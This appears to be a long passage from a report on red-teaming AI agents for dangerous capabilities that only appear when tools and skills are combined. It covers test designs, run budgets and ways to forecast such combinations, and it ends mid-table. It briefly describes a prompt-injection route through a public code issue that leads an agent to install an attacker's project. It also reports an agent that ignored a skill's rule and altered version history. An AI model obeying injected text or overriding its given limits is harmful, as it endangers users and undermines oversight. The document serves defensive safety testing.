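Forty components form 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and about a trillion sets of all sizes. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid for a long cyber attempt, running every pair 20 times would cost $156,000, and doing the same for every triple would cost almost $2 million. Testers need far fewer runs if they switch on many components at once and then narrow down which ones produced the result. These shortcuts rely on assumptions about how components interact, and some of those assumptions fail for AI agents.

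### Four results for one pair

To measure what a pair of components adds, testers need four results on the same tasks: with neither component, with only A, with only B, and with both. If the two effects simply added up, the result with both would be A + B − neither. The interaction effect is whatever is left over:

interaction = both − A − B + neither

For the harm rates in the lookup test by Xie and colleagues, this gives 33.6 (both skills) − 0 (lookup only) − 1.4 (action only) + 0 (neither), or 32.2 percentage points. Individual models ranged from 90.0 points for DeepSeek-V4 to −1.2 for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a slightly lower harm rate with both skills than with the action skill alone.

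Leaving out the "neither" result would have made no difference in that test, because it was zero, but it makes a large difference in the test by Wang and colleagues. In their test, models agreed to download and run an unknown program in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 with one skill, 12 with the other, and 11 with both. A tester who skipped the first condition and assumed it was zero would calculate an interaction of −12 out of 18, or −67 points, instead of the correct +5 out of 18, or +28 points. The interaction is positive because adding the second skill didn't reduce compliance any further. It doesn't mean the pair is dangerous, since the models complied less with both skills than with none. With only 18 trials per condition, the margin of error is about 40 points either way, so the true interaction could also be zero.

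A fifth condition, A with an unrelated component, shows how much of a change comes from adding any component. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this condition to study a coding agent that has two skills for the same job. The agent's use of the originally installed skill fell by 19.9 points when a similar skill was present and by 5.9 points when an unrelated one was. The similarity therefore accounted for about 14 of the 19.9 points.

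The study also shows why testers must measure the right outcome. Agents completed their tasks just as often with the similar skill, so a test of task completion would have found no effect. But in one run, the agent followed the similar skill and changed the project's version history, which the installed skill had forbidden.

### Points, ratios and odds

Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In an invented example, an agent succeeds 1% of the time with neither component, 5% with A, 10% with B and 50% with both.

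| Scale | Expected with both if there is no interaction | Actual result compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 14% | Much higher |
| Ratios | 50% | The same |
| Log-odds | 37% | Somewhat higher |

On the ratio scale, A multiplies the success rate by five and B by ten, so together they should multiply it by 50, and they do. Effects multiply this way when a task has several steps and each component repairs a different one. The interaction can therefore be large in percentage points even when each component multiplies success by the same factor as it does alone. But ratios can predict impossible results, such as a success rate of 200%. Log-odds avoid this by taking the logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so that effects add.

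Neither ratios nor odds work well when some results are zero. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each condition. In the lookup test, the two zeros then cancel out, and the odds of harm with both skills are about 36 times what the separate results predict. A single harmful trial with only the lookup skill, out of about 6,750, would have cut that to about 12. Percentage points are more stable here and are the natural scale for estimating how much harm a combination could do. Testers should publish all four results so that others can use whichever scale they need.

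### Covering every pair in a few runs

Software testers have a standard way to check many settings at once. A covering array is a list of runs that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three. Ministry of Testing, a website for software testers, gives an array for five on/off settings. With AI components as the settings, it looks like this:

| Run | Web search | Code runner | Memory | Second model | Planner |
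|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | either | on | off | off | off |
| 6 | either | off | on | on | on |

For any two columns, the six runs include on-on, on-off, off-on and off-off. Running every possible set-up would take 32 runs.

The savings grow with the number of components. Nine runs are enough to test every pair among 40 components in all four on/off combinations. In the first run, every component is off. In the other eight, each component is on exactly five times, and no two components are on in the same five runs. There are 56 ways to choose five runs out of eight, so each of the 40 components can have a different set. Any two components are then on together in at least two runs, and each is on in at least one run where the other is off.

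NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives a larger example, a phone app with nine settings of three to five values each. The app has 172,800 possible set-ups, but 29 runs cover every pair of values and 137 cover every triple. In general, the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of settings, but steeply with the number of settings in each combination.

### How many settings cause a software fault

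Covering arrays work well if most faults depend on only a few settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. In that system, 67% of the faults needed only one condition to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. The paper compared this with earlier work on medical devices, where testing every pair of settings would have found 97% of the faults and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, no fault needed more than six.

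These figures are tentative, partly because only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions involved. In one spacecraft's planning software, tests of every pair found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in two other parts. Faults that need a rare combination of conditions are also less likely to turn up and be reported. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive", and NIST warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

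Kuhn and colleagues also noted that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. This matters for AI agents, because an agent that reads a malicious web page before opening a private file may behave differently from one that reads the page afterwards.

### Designs that researchers have used on AI

In AI testing, covering arrays have mostly been used to vary a model's input. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, for example, used one to rearrange the answer options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that such methods aim to cover many combinations but don't predict how a model will behave in the ones they leave out.

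Experiments on agents' components more often use factorial designs, which run every combination of a few components or a carefully chosen fraction of them. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) ran all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into the language of a proof checker. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studied four components and ran eight of the 16 combinations. Adding or removing one component at a time needs fewer runs, but its researchers rejected that method because two components that help only together could each appear useless.

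Running only half the combinations loses some information. With four components, a half-size design measures each component's own effect separately from the pairs, but it doesn't separate the effect of one pair from that of the other two components together. One such design also left out the combination that its results predicted would be best, so the researchers had to add it afterwards. With five components, a half-size design can separate all the pairs, as in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which tested design choices for small language models. But it doesn't separate each pair's effect from the three-way effect of the remaining components. That is acceptable if three-way effects are small, but a tester can't assume they are when looking for dangers that appear only when three components are present.

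### Why a dangerous capability is different from a fault

Kuhn's finding that software faults rarely need more than six conditions is no reason to expect the same limit for capabilities. A program with many parts fails if one of them breaks, so one or two bad settings are often enough to cause a fault. A capability requires all the necessary parts to work at the same time. The number of components it needs depends on how many steps the task has and how many of those the model can do without help.

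The array above covers every pair, but no run has web search, the code runner and the second model all on, so a capability that needs all three would never appear. If each component is on in about half the runs, a capability that needs eight particular components will appear in only about one run in 256.

Dangerous capabilities can be easier to test for than faults. A fault may depend on a setting being off, so testers have to try the setting both on and off. If a dangerous capability requires only that certain components be present, and nothing else interferes, a single run with all 40 components on covers every combination.

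### Searching by halves

If the system with everything on is dangerous, the tester still has to find which components are responsible. Removing components one at a time takes 40 further tests. Halving the group of suspected components at each step is faster and leads to a minimal unsafe set.

Suppose that components 7, 19 and 31 are dangerous together. The tester first finds that all 40 components together are unsafe, then tries components 1 to 20, which are safe because 31 is missing. Components 1 to 30 are also safe, but 1 to 35, 1 to 32 and 1 to 31 are all unsafe. Adding 31 made the set unsafe, so the tester includes it in every later test and searches the first 30 in the same way, finding 19 and then 7. A last test with only those three confirms that they are enough. The search takes 16 tests in this example and never more than 20 for three components among 40. Testing every triple would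 take 9,880.

Three more tests can show whether this is the only dangerous set. The tester switches on everything except component 7, then everything except 19, then everything except 31. If all three systems are safe, every dangerous set contains all three components, so there is no separate one to find. If one is unsafe, the tester searches it for another dangerous set.

The method assumes that adding a component never removes a danger. If one of the 40 components is a filter that blocks outgoing messages, the full system may pass the test, and the tester would wrongly conclude that a trillion smaller systems are safe.

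Ordinary components can also hide a dangerous capability, because adding them can lower a system's performance. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on two benchmarks. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions. A set of three components solved 43 of 100 maths problems, compared with 24 for all five. The loss was smaller for a larger Llama model and almost disappeared for Claude Haiku 4.5, so it may matter less for the strongest models. A long list of components can also make it harder to choose the right one. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Song and Wei in which expanding a library of useful skills to 202 reduced the pass rate by 21 points on average.

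Besides switching off removable safeguards, testers can try random subsets of the components. If each component has a three-in-four chance of being on, a subset has about a 10.5% chance of containing three particular components and lacking one particular blocker. With 27 random subsets, there is a 95% chance that at least one meets both conditions.

Halving also relies on each test giving the right answer. Suppose the dangerous set works only 30% of the time and the tester runs each set-up once. If the set-up with components 1 to 35 is unsafe but fails in its one run, the tester will search among 36 to 40 and wrongly identify a harmless component as dangerous. The example above includes ten tests of unsafe systems, and if each is run once, the chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million. If the tester instead runs each test several times and counts a system as unsafe if any run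 succeeds, the chance of getting all ten right is 75% with ten runs per test and 99% with 20.

Repeating the test can cause the opposite mistake if some systems occasionally succeed by other means. A system with a 1.4% success rate, like the action skill alone, would succeed at least once in 20 runs about 25% of the time. The search could then stop too early and leave out an important component. If the tester requires two successes in 20 runs, that mistake happens 3% of the time, and the tester still misses a system with a 30% success rate less than 1% of the time.

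### How many runs are enough

When a combination fails every test, the number of runs determines how high its true success rate could still plausibly be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. After 20 failures, the success rate could still be about 15%, and it takes about 300 failures to bring the bound down to 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

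Pooling runs from different combinations tightens the bound on their average success rate, but not on the rate of each combination. If testers run each of 780 pairs 20 times and none of the 15,600 runs succeeds, the average success rate is probably below 0.02%. One pair could still have a rate of 10%, because a pair like that fails 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Similarly, 300 failures on one task are weak evidence about other tasks.

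Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring one success rate, because the errors in all four results add to the uncertainty. With 50 runs per condition and rates like those of Xie and colleagues, the margin of error is about 13 points, so an interaction of 32 points would be detectable. With rates near 50%, the margin would be 28 points, and reducing it to 10 points would take almost 400 runs per condition. Yan and colleagues spent about $5,550 on the thousands of runs they needed to compare hundreds of pairs of skills, or roughly a dollar a run, and each run of a long attack on a simulated network costs far more.

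### Choosing combinations from a threat model

Testers can also reduce the number of combinations by working backwards from a threat model and listing the components that could help with each step of an attack. If an attack has four steps and each step has three components that could do it, there are 81 sets to test, compared with 91,390 possible sets of four from 40 components.

In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) automated a version of this for 13,598 skills (about 92 million pairs) that had passed a registry's security review. A program summarised what each skill can receive, produce and change, then linked two skills only if the agent could see one's output and pass it to the other in a usable form. It followed these links from private or untrusted data to forbidden operations, such as sending data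 out or running unauthorised code.

One of the routes it found combined two skills, neither of which was malicious. The first reads public issues on a code-hosting site, and the second installs and runs software projects. An attacker could post an issue containing instructions, and the agent would read them and install the attacker's project.

The program found 612 such routes and reduced the search by 85.3%. In tests with one language model, 85.6% of the routes worked, compared with 16.5% of those found by matching labels and 18.2% of those found from links alone. Wang and colleagues used a method close to label matching, and their reviewer also confirmed only about 18% of the matches. Following the data therefore seems to be a much better way to choose what to test. However, the program looked for only four kinds of forbidden outcome, and the 85.6% doesn't measure how many dangerous routes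 the program missed.

A threat model covers only attacks that someone has thought of, so testers should keep part of the budget for combinations it leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) compared budgets of 10 to 100 automatically generated tests in two simulated environments. Larger budgets revealed more kinds of unsafe tool use, though each increase added less than the one before. Once extra tests find little, generating tests a different way may be more useful.

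### When a new component appears

Adding one component to a list of 40 creates 40 new pairs and 780 new triples, and it doubles the total number of sets. Testers don't have to start again if the first 40 were safe together and adding components never suppresses a danger. Any new danger must then involve the new component, and one test of all 41 will reveal it. The tester can keep the new component on while searching for the others that contribute to the danger.

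Even that is too much work for every release. Li and colleagues report that the registry ClawHub had more than 65,000 skills in June 2026, so each new skill could form over 65,000 new pairs. A quick automatic check can handle most of them. Wang and colleagues' check takes less than a millisecond when a user installs a skill, but it can only find combinations that match its ten rules.

Full tests make sense when a release could change many results at once. The clearest case is a new model, because it can make a previously unreliable step reliable in every system that uses it. Full tests also make sense for the first component that gives an agent a new kind of access, such as the ability to spend money, and for a scaffold or technique that produces a large gain on harmless tasks. A sharp fall in price also matters, since an attacker can then afford many more attempts. Removing a safeguard can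 also be a reason to retest.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, tracks whether tests are out of date by dividing the number of models tested by the number the agent is meant to work with. A company that has tested all four of its supported models has 100% coverage, which falls to 80% when it adds a fifth. Testers could calculate the same fraction for scaffolds or tools. For attacks, the denominator should be the number of models an attacker could use, which is larger than the number the company supports.

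### Models from other developers

Other companies own much of what is on that list. Harm rates varied widely between models in the lookup test, so one model's results are a poor substitute for another's.

Two developers could test a pair of models without giving each other access. They would agree on a task and divide it into steps. Each would run its own model without refusals on its steps, then pass on the output. This would measure what the models could do together if an attacker got past their safeguards. It works best when the steps are known in advance, since a long exchange between the models would require constant contact between the companies. A government institute that already tests several companies' models with safeguards off, as AISI did with OpenAI's, could run both models itself.

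Testers can use an open model without refusals in place of a competitor's model that is about as capable. If the combination succeeds, the danger is real regardless of what the competitor's model would have done, because an attacker could use the open model too. If it fails, the test provides little evidence about how a stronger closed model would perform.

### A plan for 2,000 runs

Suppose a developer has 40 components, $20,000 and a simulated network on which each run costs $10. A computer can check whether the agent reached its target. The developer could divide the 2,000 runs as follows:

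| Step | Runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest model with a command line, web search and public software | 200 | Danger that needs no unusual component; no success gives an upper bound of 1.5% |
| All 40 components, with removable safeguards off | 100 | Any set that works despite the other components; no success gives an upper bound of 3% |
| 27 random subsets, 20 runs each | 540 | Sets that some other component was hiding |
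| 20 sets chosen from threat models, 20 runs each | 400 | Likely attacks that need only a few components |
| Halving search, up to 20 tests of 20 runs | 400 | Which components are responsible |
| Four conditions for the resulting pair, 50 runs each | 200 | How much the pair adds to its parts |
| Reserve for new components | 160 | Changes after the first tests |

The developer should test the strongest model with ordinary tools first. If that model succeeds, there is little point in searching for a special combination, and the developer should spend the remaining money on finding out how reliable and cheap the attack is and whether safeguards stop it.

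If the model fails alone but the full system succeeds, the developer can go straight to the halving search and skip the 940 runs set aside for random and chosen sets. If the search finds three components rather than two, measuring their interaction takes eight conditions, so the same 200 runs provide only 25 per condition.

If nothing succeeds, the random subsets would probably have revealed a set of three components that works at least 15% of the time when unblocked and has only one blocker. Larger sets are easier to miss. The chance that at least one of the 27 subsets includes all the right components and excludes the blocker is 95% for a set of three, but 81% for a set of five. The subsets also contain 30 components on average, so an agent that gets confused by a long list of tools could fail in all of them. The smaller sets from threat models help with this.

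The developer could then use the 400 runs set aside for the halving search to triple the number of runs for the ten most worrying sets. The reserve pays for 20 runs of the full system for each of eight new components. It wouldn't be enough for a new model, which would require repeating at least the first two steps, at a cost of $3,000.

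## Forecasting which combinations will work

Forecasters need to know which combinations will start working as new components arrive, but tests can only cover the components testers already have. A simple growth law shows why complicated combinations are rare at first and then multiply quickly. Statistical models trained on patents and research papers are good at predicting which combinations people will try, but much worse at predicting which will succeed. Forecasters can also list the parts a harmful capability needs and watch for the missing one to become available, but an error in the list can give them false confidence.

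### How a part becomes more useful

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) treats a product as a set of parts. A recipe book lists which sets make a product, and anyone who has all the parts in a recipe can make that product. A part's usefulness to someone is the number of products containing it that they can make, so it depends on which other parts they have.

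Their growth law follows from a short argument. Suppose someone has a certain part, and a product needs that part and *c* − 1 others. If they have a random fraction *f* of all parts, the chance that they have all the others is about *f*^(*c*−1). When their number of parts grows by a factor of *x*, that chance grows by a factor of about *x*^(*c*−1). Let *u*(*n*, *c*) be the number of products with *c* parts that contain the part and that someone with *n* parts can make. The part's future usefulness is then about

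*u*(*n*, 1) + *u*(*n*, 2)*x* + *u*(*n*, 3)*x*² + …

A part that matters little today can therefore overtake one that matters a lot. Suppose part A is in ten two-part products, while part B is in one two-part product and two four-part products.

| Number of parts | Usefulness of A (10*x*) | Usefulness of B (*x* + 2*x*³) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's number | 10 | 3 |
| Twice as many | 20 | 18 |
| Three times as many | 30 | 57 |

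B overtakes A when the number of parts has grown about 2.1-fold.

Fink and colleagues tested the law on 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. With only the first third of the ingredients in alphabetical order, from almond to fenugreek, a cook could make 597 of the recipes, or about 1%. The law predicts a steep drop like this, because a third of the ingredients is enough for about 1 in 9 two-ingredient recipes but only 1 in 243 five-ingredient recipes.

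They then used the small kitchen to forecast the full one. In the small kitchen, cocoa was in 89 recipes and cayenne in 43. The law predicted that cayenne would overtake cocoa in the full kitchen, with 3,569 recipes to 1,485. Cayenne did overtake cocoa, but the actual counts were 7,950 and 4,801, so both forecasts were less than half the true value. On the logarithmic scale that Fink and colleagues use, the errors are only about 9% and 13%.

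Even the correct prediction about cayenne depended on a single recipe. The small kitchen had one cayenne recipe with eight ingredients, which the law multiplies by 3⁷, so it accounts for 2,187 of the 3,569 predicted recipes. Without it, the law would have predicted 1,382 cayenne recipes, with cocoa still ahead. Complicated products affect these forecasts most, but a small collection of parts provides very few examples of them.

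Fink and colleagues also studied 1,158 software products, which resemble AI systems more closely than recipes do. The products were built from 993 development tools, and these tools changed places in the usefulness rankings more often than ingredients did. The most useful tools differed significantly between a firm that had 40 tools and one that had 160. JavaScript and the version-control program Git tended to rise in the rankings as a firm gained tools, because they appear in products that use many tools. AI testers might make a serious mistake if they dropped every component that adds nothing to today's agents, since some of these could be like part B.

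### What a tester with 80% of the parts would miss

The same reasoning gives the share of all products that someone can make. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) shows that the average number of *c*-part products someone can make is proportional to the number of sets of *c* parts that can be drawn from the parts they have. Someone with a fraction *f* of all the parts can therefore make about *f*^*c* of these products. A tester with 80% of the parts could make about 64% of two-part products, a third of five-part products and 11% of ten-part products.

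The law also implies that a thorough set of tests can quickly become out of date. If the number of available components grew from 40 to 50, the number of working five-part products would roughly triple. A tester who had tried every combination of the original 40 components would have seen only 31% of those working products.

These figures assume that people acquire parts at random, but the 20% of parts a tester lacks are unlikely to be random. A developer probably has all the common tools, though it may lack classified data and competitors' models without refusals. The developer could build none of the dangerous combinations if each needed one of those missing parts, or all of them if they needed only common tools. The law still holds on average when certain parts tend to appear together in products, although individual results then vary more.

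The law also gives every product equal weight. Fink and colleagues chose this approach because a product's value depends on the market and can change. But for a safety tester, a thousand new ways to summarise documents matter less than one new way to break into a power company. The law can't be used to estimate what share of new combinations will be dangerous.

The third assumption is that the recipe book never changes, and it is the least realistic for AI. A better language model can make combinations work that failed with the old one, even though the list of parts stays the same. Finished products also become parts of other products. Fink and Teimouri give the example of GPS, which needs only three parts if atomic clocks, satellites and receivers already exist, but at least 13 when starting from more basic parts. Someone with a random 80% of all parts would have all three about half the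 time, but all 13 only about 5% of the time.

AI developers do something similar when they package a working set of tools as one agent skill. Most possible packages wouldn't help, because each one adds another part to keep track of. Fink and Teimouri examined 65 million groups of up to five ingredients to see whether treating each group as a single ingredient would let a cook with a given number of ingredients make more recipes. Fewer than 10,000 groups helped, and 97% of those were complete recipes. If AI is similar, forecasters should pay most attention to packages that are already useful on their own. A few good packages can have a large effect. Fink and Teimouri turned the best pair of parts into a new part 20 times in a row, which multiplied the number of makeable products by between 2 and 28, depending on the field.

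### Predicting which parts people will combine

The growth law estimates how many new products will appear, but not which ones. To predict particular combinations, researchers build a network from records of past ones. Each point is a technology or research topic, and a line joins any two that have appeared together in a patent or paper. Researchers then rank the unconnected pairs by how likely they are to become connected.

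Most methods rely on popularity and similarity. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) combines them in a formula for the expected number of patents that contain both code A and code B:

*N*_A × *N*_B × exp(*c*₀ + *c*₁*S*)

*N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of patents with each code, *S* is the similarity of the two codes, and the constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ come from past patents. If both codes become twice as common and *S* stays the same, the forecast quadruples. Two codes are similar if they tend to appear alongside the same other codes, so a computer can calculate *S* for codes that have never appeared together.

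Tacchella, Napoletano and Pietronero (2020), in *The Language of Innovation*, applied this idea of similarity to about 30 million patents from 1980 to 2011. They trained a small neural network to predict a patent's other classification codes from one of them, which placed codes with similar uses close together. For example, the codes for vehicle equipment and road speed control moved closer before they first appeared together in patents for automatic obstacle avoidance. They counted a new pair only if it appeared more often than expected from how common each code was, to exclude pairs that appeared together only because both codes were common.

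*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) used the wording of 1.3 million European patents and found that inventors start to describe two technologies in similar ways long before anyone combines them. In 2006, pairs that would first appear together in 2023 were already more similar, on average, than random pairs. This similarity helps to identify likely pairs, but it is a poor guide to timing if it can be present 17 years before they are combined.

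*Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) compared ten ways of predicting which AI concepts researchers would study together for the first time within one, three or five years. It used 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI. One very simple method, which added up the number of links each concept already had to others, did better than some of the machine-learning methods. These models are therefore partly predicting that researchers will combine popular topics, such as neural networks, with almost everything else.

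Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a pair that later combines ranks above one that doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Study | Candidates | AUC | Share of candidates that combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacchella and colleagues | Pairs of patent codes | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.26% or 0.06%, depending on the definition |
| Krenn and colleagues | Pairs of AI concepts | Up to 0.93 | 1% to 3% |
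| Fenoaltea and colleagues | Pairs of patent codes | 0.94 | 0.005% to 0.0025%, depending on the definition |

Adding the meaning of topics to the network also helps in other fields. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.943 for a method that uses both.

A high AUC can still produce a poor list of candidates when very few pairs combine. An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of the pairs that don't combine rank above each pair that does. With 20 million candidates, that would be 1.2 million pairs. Tacchella and colleagues also reported an F1 score, which is high only if most flagged pairs are correct and the method finds most of the pairs that combine. Their best score was 0.104 out of 1 when 20,000 pairs counted as new combinations. A method that flagged 20,000 pairs and got about 2,100 right would have that score.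 Its choices would be right 40 times as often as random ones, but nine in ten would be wrong. At 20 runs per pair and $10 per run, testing all 20,000 would cost $4 million.

These forecasts also cover only pairs of technologies. Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge that many inventions combine three or more in ways that an analysis of pairs misses. The technology codes they use are broad, so the forecasts can't detect a new combination of two technologies that share a code.

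### Why predicting an attempt isn't predicting success

A new line in one of these networks shows that somebody tried a combination or at least wrote about it. Krenn and colleagues state that their predictions don't indicate whether a new combination will be important. Knowing what people will probably try is useful for safety because it shows where accidents and casual misuse could come from. It is less useful against an attacker who looks for unusual combinations.

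*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of how much harder it is to predict success. The study covered 37,960 concepts in optics and quantum physics and used citations as a rough measure of success. Its model predicted which pairs of concepts never studied together would reach a given number of citations within three years, with an AUC above 0.9 in most cases. But a pair can't gain citations until someone studies it, so a model could do well on this test just by predicting what researchers will try.

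Gu and Krenn therefore ran a second test with only the pairs that researchers later studied. The model had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Its AUC fell to just over 0.7, and to about 0.67 on pairs from later years. Even this test was easier than a real forecast, because it left out pairs with 6 to 99 citations. The model ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" as the most promising of 694 million pairs, a choice Gu and Krenn describe as a very high-risk bet.

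The combinations that look least likely may be the most important. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, modelled whole sets of keywords instead of pairs, using about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model gives a higher probability to combinations of topics that are popular and close to each other. It distinguished real sets of keywords from random ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98, although this is a fairly easy test because many random sets make no sense.

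Shi and Evans then looked at the published papers to which their model had given the lowest probability. Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of both topics and cited journals were in the top 10% by citations. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely as random ones to be in the top 10% of patents. Uzzi and colleagues had found that the most successful papers combined mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones, whereas Shi and Evans found that success kept rising with surprise. The two studies measured novelty differently, but both suggest that a tester who chose only the most likely combinations would miss some of the most important ones.

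Neither study shows that an unusual combination will probably succeed. Both include only published work, so they leave out the surprising ideas that failed in the laboratory or were rejected by reviewers. *Bridging Concepts* (Shin and Whang, 2026) uses several language-model agents to predict which new pairs of computer science concepts will have high impact. It reports better results than earlier methods, but its data also come from published conference papers.

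Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tried to predict experimental results directly. They gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two methods of getting round a model's refusals, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea from after the model's training data ended.

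Wen and colleagues describe ordinary models as no better than random guessing, at around 50% accuracy. But they marked a model wrong if it changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places, so guessing at random each time would have scored only 25%. The ordinary models may have done better than chance. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the trained system got 64.4% right, while the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the system's score is about 14 points either way. The experts' low score is a reason not to rely on a panel to decide which combinations are worth testing.

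*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a much smaller model on a similar task. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the ideas in the main test came from the same years as those in the training data, so this is weaker evidence that the model can predict future results.

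A trained model of this kind could help testers decide what to test first. If they could test only one of two combinations, 77% accuracy would be much better than chance. But both studies were about predicting which idea was better, and safety testers need to know whether a combination will reach a dangerous level. Knowing which of two combinations is better doesn't settle that, because both may be harmless or both may be dangerous.

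### Watching for the missing part

The simplest forecasting method, which needs no statistics, is to start with a harmful capability, list everything it requires, mark what already exists and watch for the rest. When only one part is missing, its release is a warning that the capability may soon follow. The formal model of combinations uses the same method when it counts each rule's missing inputs.

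The library example shows how a wrong list of parts can mislead. Suppose the forecaster lists a language model, a code runner and the lending database, and the library has no code runner. The forecaster would expect the capability only after the library got one. But if the database has its own search page, the librarian could paste the model's query into it and get the answer without a code runner. The capability would then arrive without warning because the list included an unnecessary part. Leaving out a necessary part causes a false alarm. If the database had no dates of birth, the library could install a code runner and still be unable to count readers under twenty-five.

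For dangerous capabilities, listing an unnecessary item is the worse mistake because it makes people feel safe. This mistake is becoming more likely as models improve, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can build missing tools themselves.

A list can also be correct but describe only one of several routes. Suppose there are four routes to a capability, each missing a different part, and each part has an independent 20% chance of appearing within a year. A forecaster who knew about only one route would put the chance of the capability becoming possible that year at 20%, but the chance that at least one of the four parts appears is 59%.

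A list should also state how good each part has to be. Google's Big Sleep uses a code browser, a debugger and a language model, all of which existed well before the system found a security flaw in 2024. A better list would have set a minimum success rate for the model at guessing where flaws might be. In the protein design workflow that Cai and colleagues tested, raising Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on each of its two weakest steps from 30% to 90% would raise its estimated chance of getting every step right from 2.7% to 24%, without any new part.

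Forecasters can avoid some of these errors by listing functions instead of products. For example, "a way to run a query" covers both the code runner and the search page. They can also check a list on a harmless system that needs similar parts. If the system still works after they remove an item, the item wasn't necessary. Some parts, such as unpublished software flaws, will remain hard to track because their owners keep them secret. A forecaster may therefore have to assume that a well-funded attacker already has them.

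With many lists, forecasters also have to decide which missing parts to watch most closely. Suppose part X would complete one list today, while six lists each lack part Y and one other part. X looks more important because Y wouldn't complete any list yet. But if the other missing part arrives for three of those six lists, Y would complete three at once. Fink and colleagues found the same kind of crossover with cayenne and cocoa.

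Forecasters should list what a combination is thought to need and test it when nearly every item is in place, without waiting for the last one. If it already works, the missing item was unnecessary. If it still fails once every item is in place, either the list is incomplete or one of the parts isn't reliable enough.

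## Forecasting how capable combined systems will be, and when

A list of missing parts can show that a combination is close, but not how well it will work. To estimate that, forecasters extend trends in test scores. These trends are more useful for models and computing budgets than for scaffolds, and almost useless for assets that governments and companies keep secret. Forecasters also have to estimate whether anyone will build a combination. When several combinations need the same missing part, the odds change in ways that are easy to get wrong.

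### From release date to agent score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast in February of that year how well AI agents would perform at the start of 2026. Their method has two steps. The first predicts the best model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The second predicts a benchmark score from that rating:

rating = *a* × release date + *b*

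score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* × rating + *d*))

The first formula is a straight line fitted to the best models of their time, and the second is an S-shaped curve fitted to all the models tested. On such a curve, equal rises in the rating multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose ratings rise by 100 points a year and every 100 points triples the odds. A score of 25% would become 50% after one year, 75% after two and 90% after three.

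Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 older models. They fitted each method to earlier models, then predicted how the best later ones would score on six benchmarks. The typical errors (root-mean-square errors), in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
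| Through a general score based on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They used the second-best method because almost every leading model has a Chatbot Arena rating. The comparison is weak evidence for forecasts a year ahead, since it included few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. It also used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, not tests of agents.

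Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts of agent performance, one with little elicitation and one with the best available. The first used only their own tests of 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python environment, a file editor and a 50-message limit. The second added the best published results. The gap was already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

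### What agents had reached by early 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 on benchmarks including Cybench and RE-Bench, along with predictions from a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Cybench is a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1.

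| Benchmark | Forecast, little elicitation | Forecast, best elicitation | Survey median | Best score |
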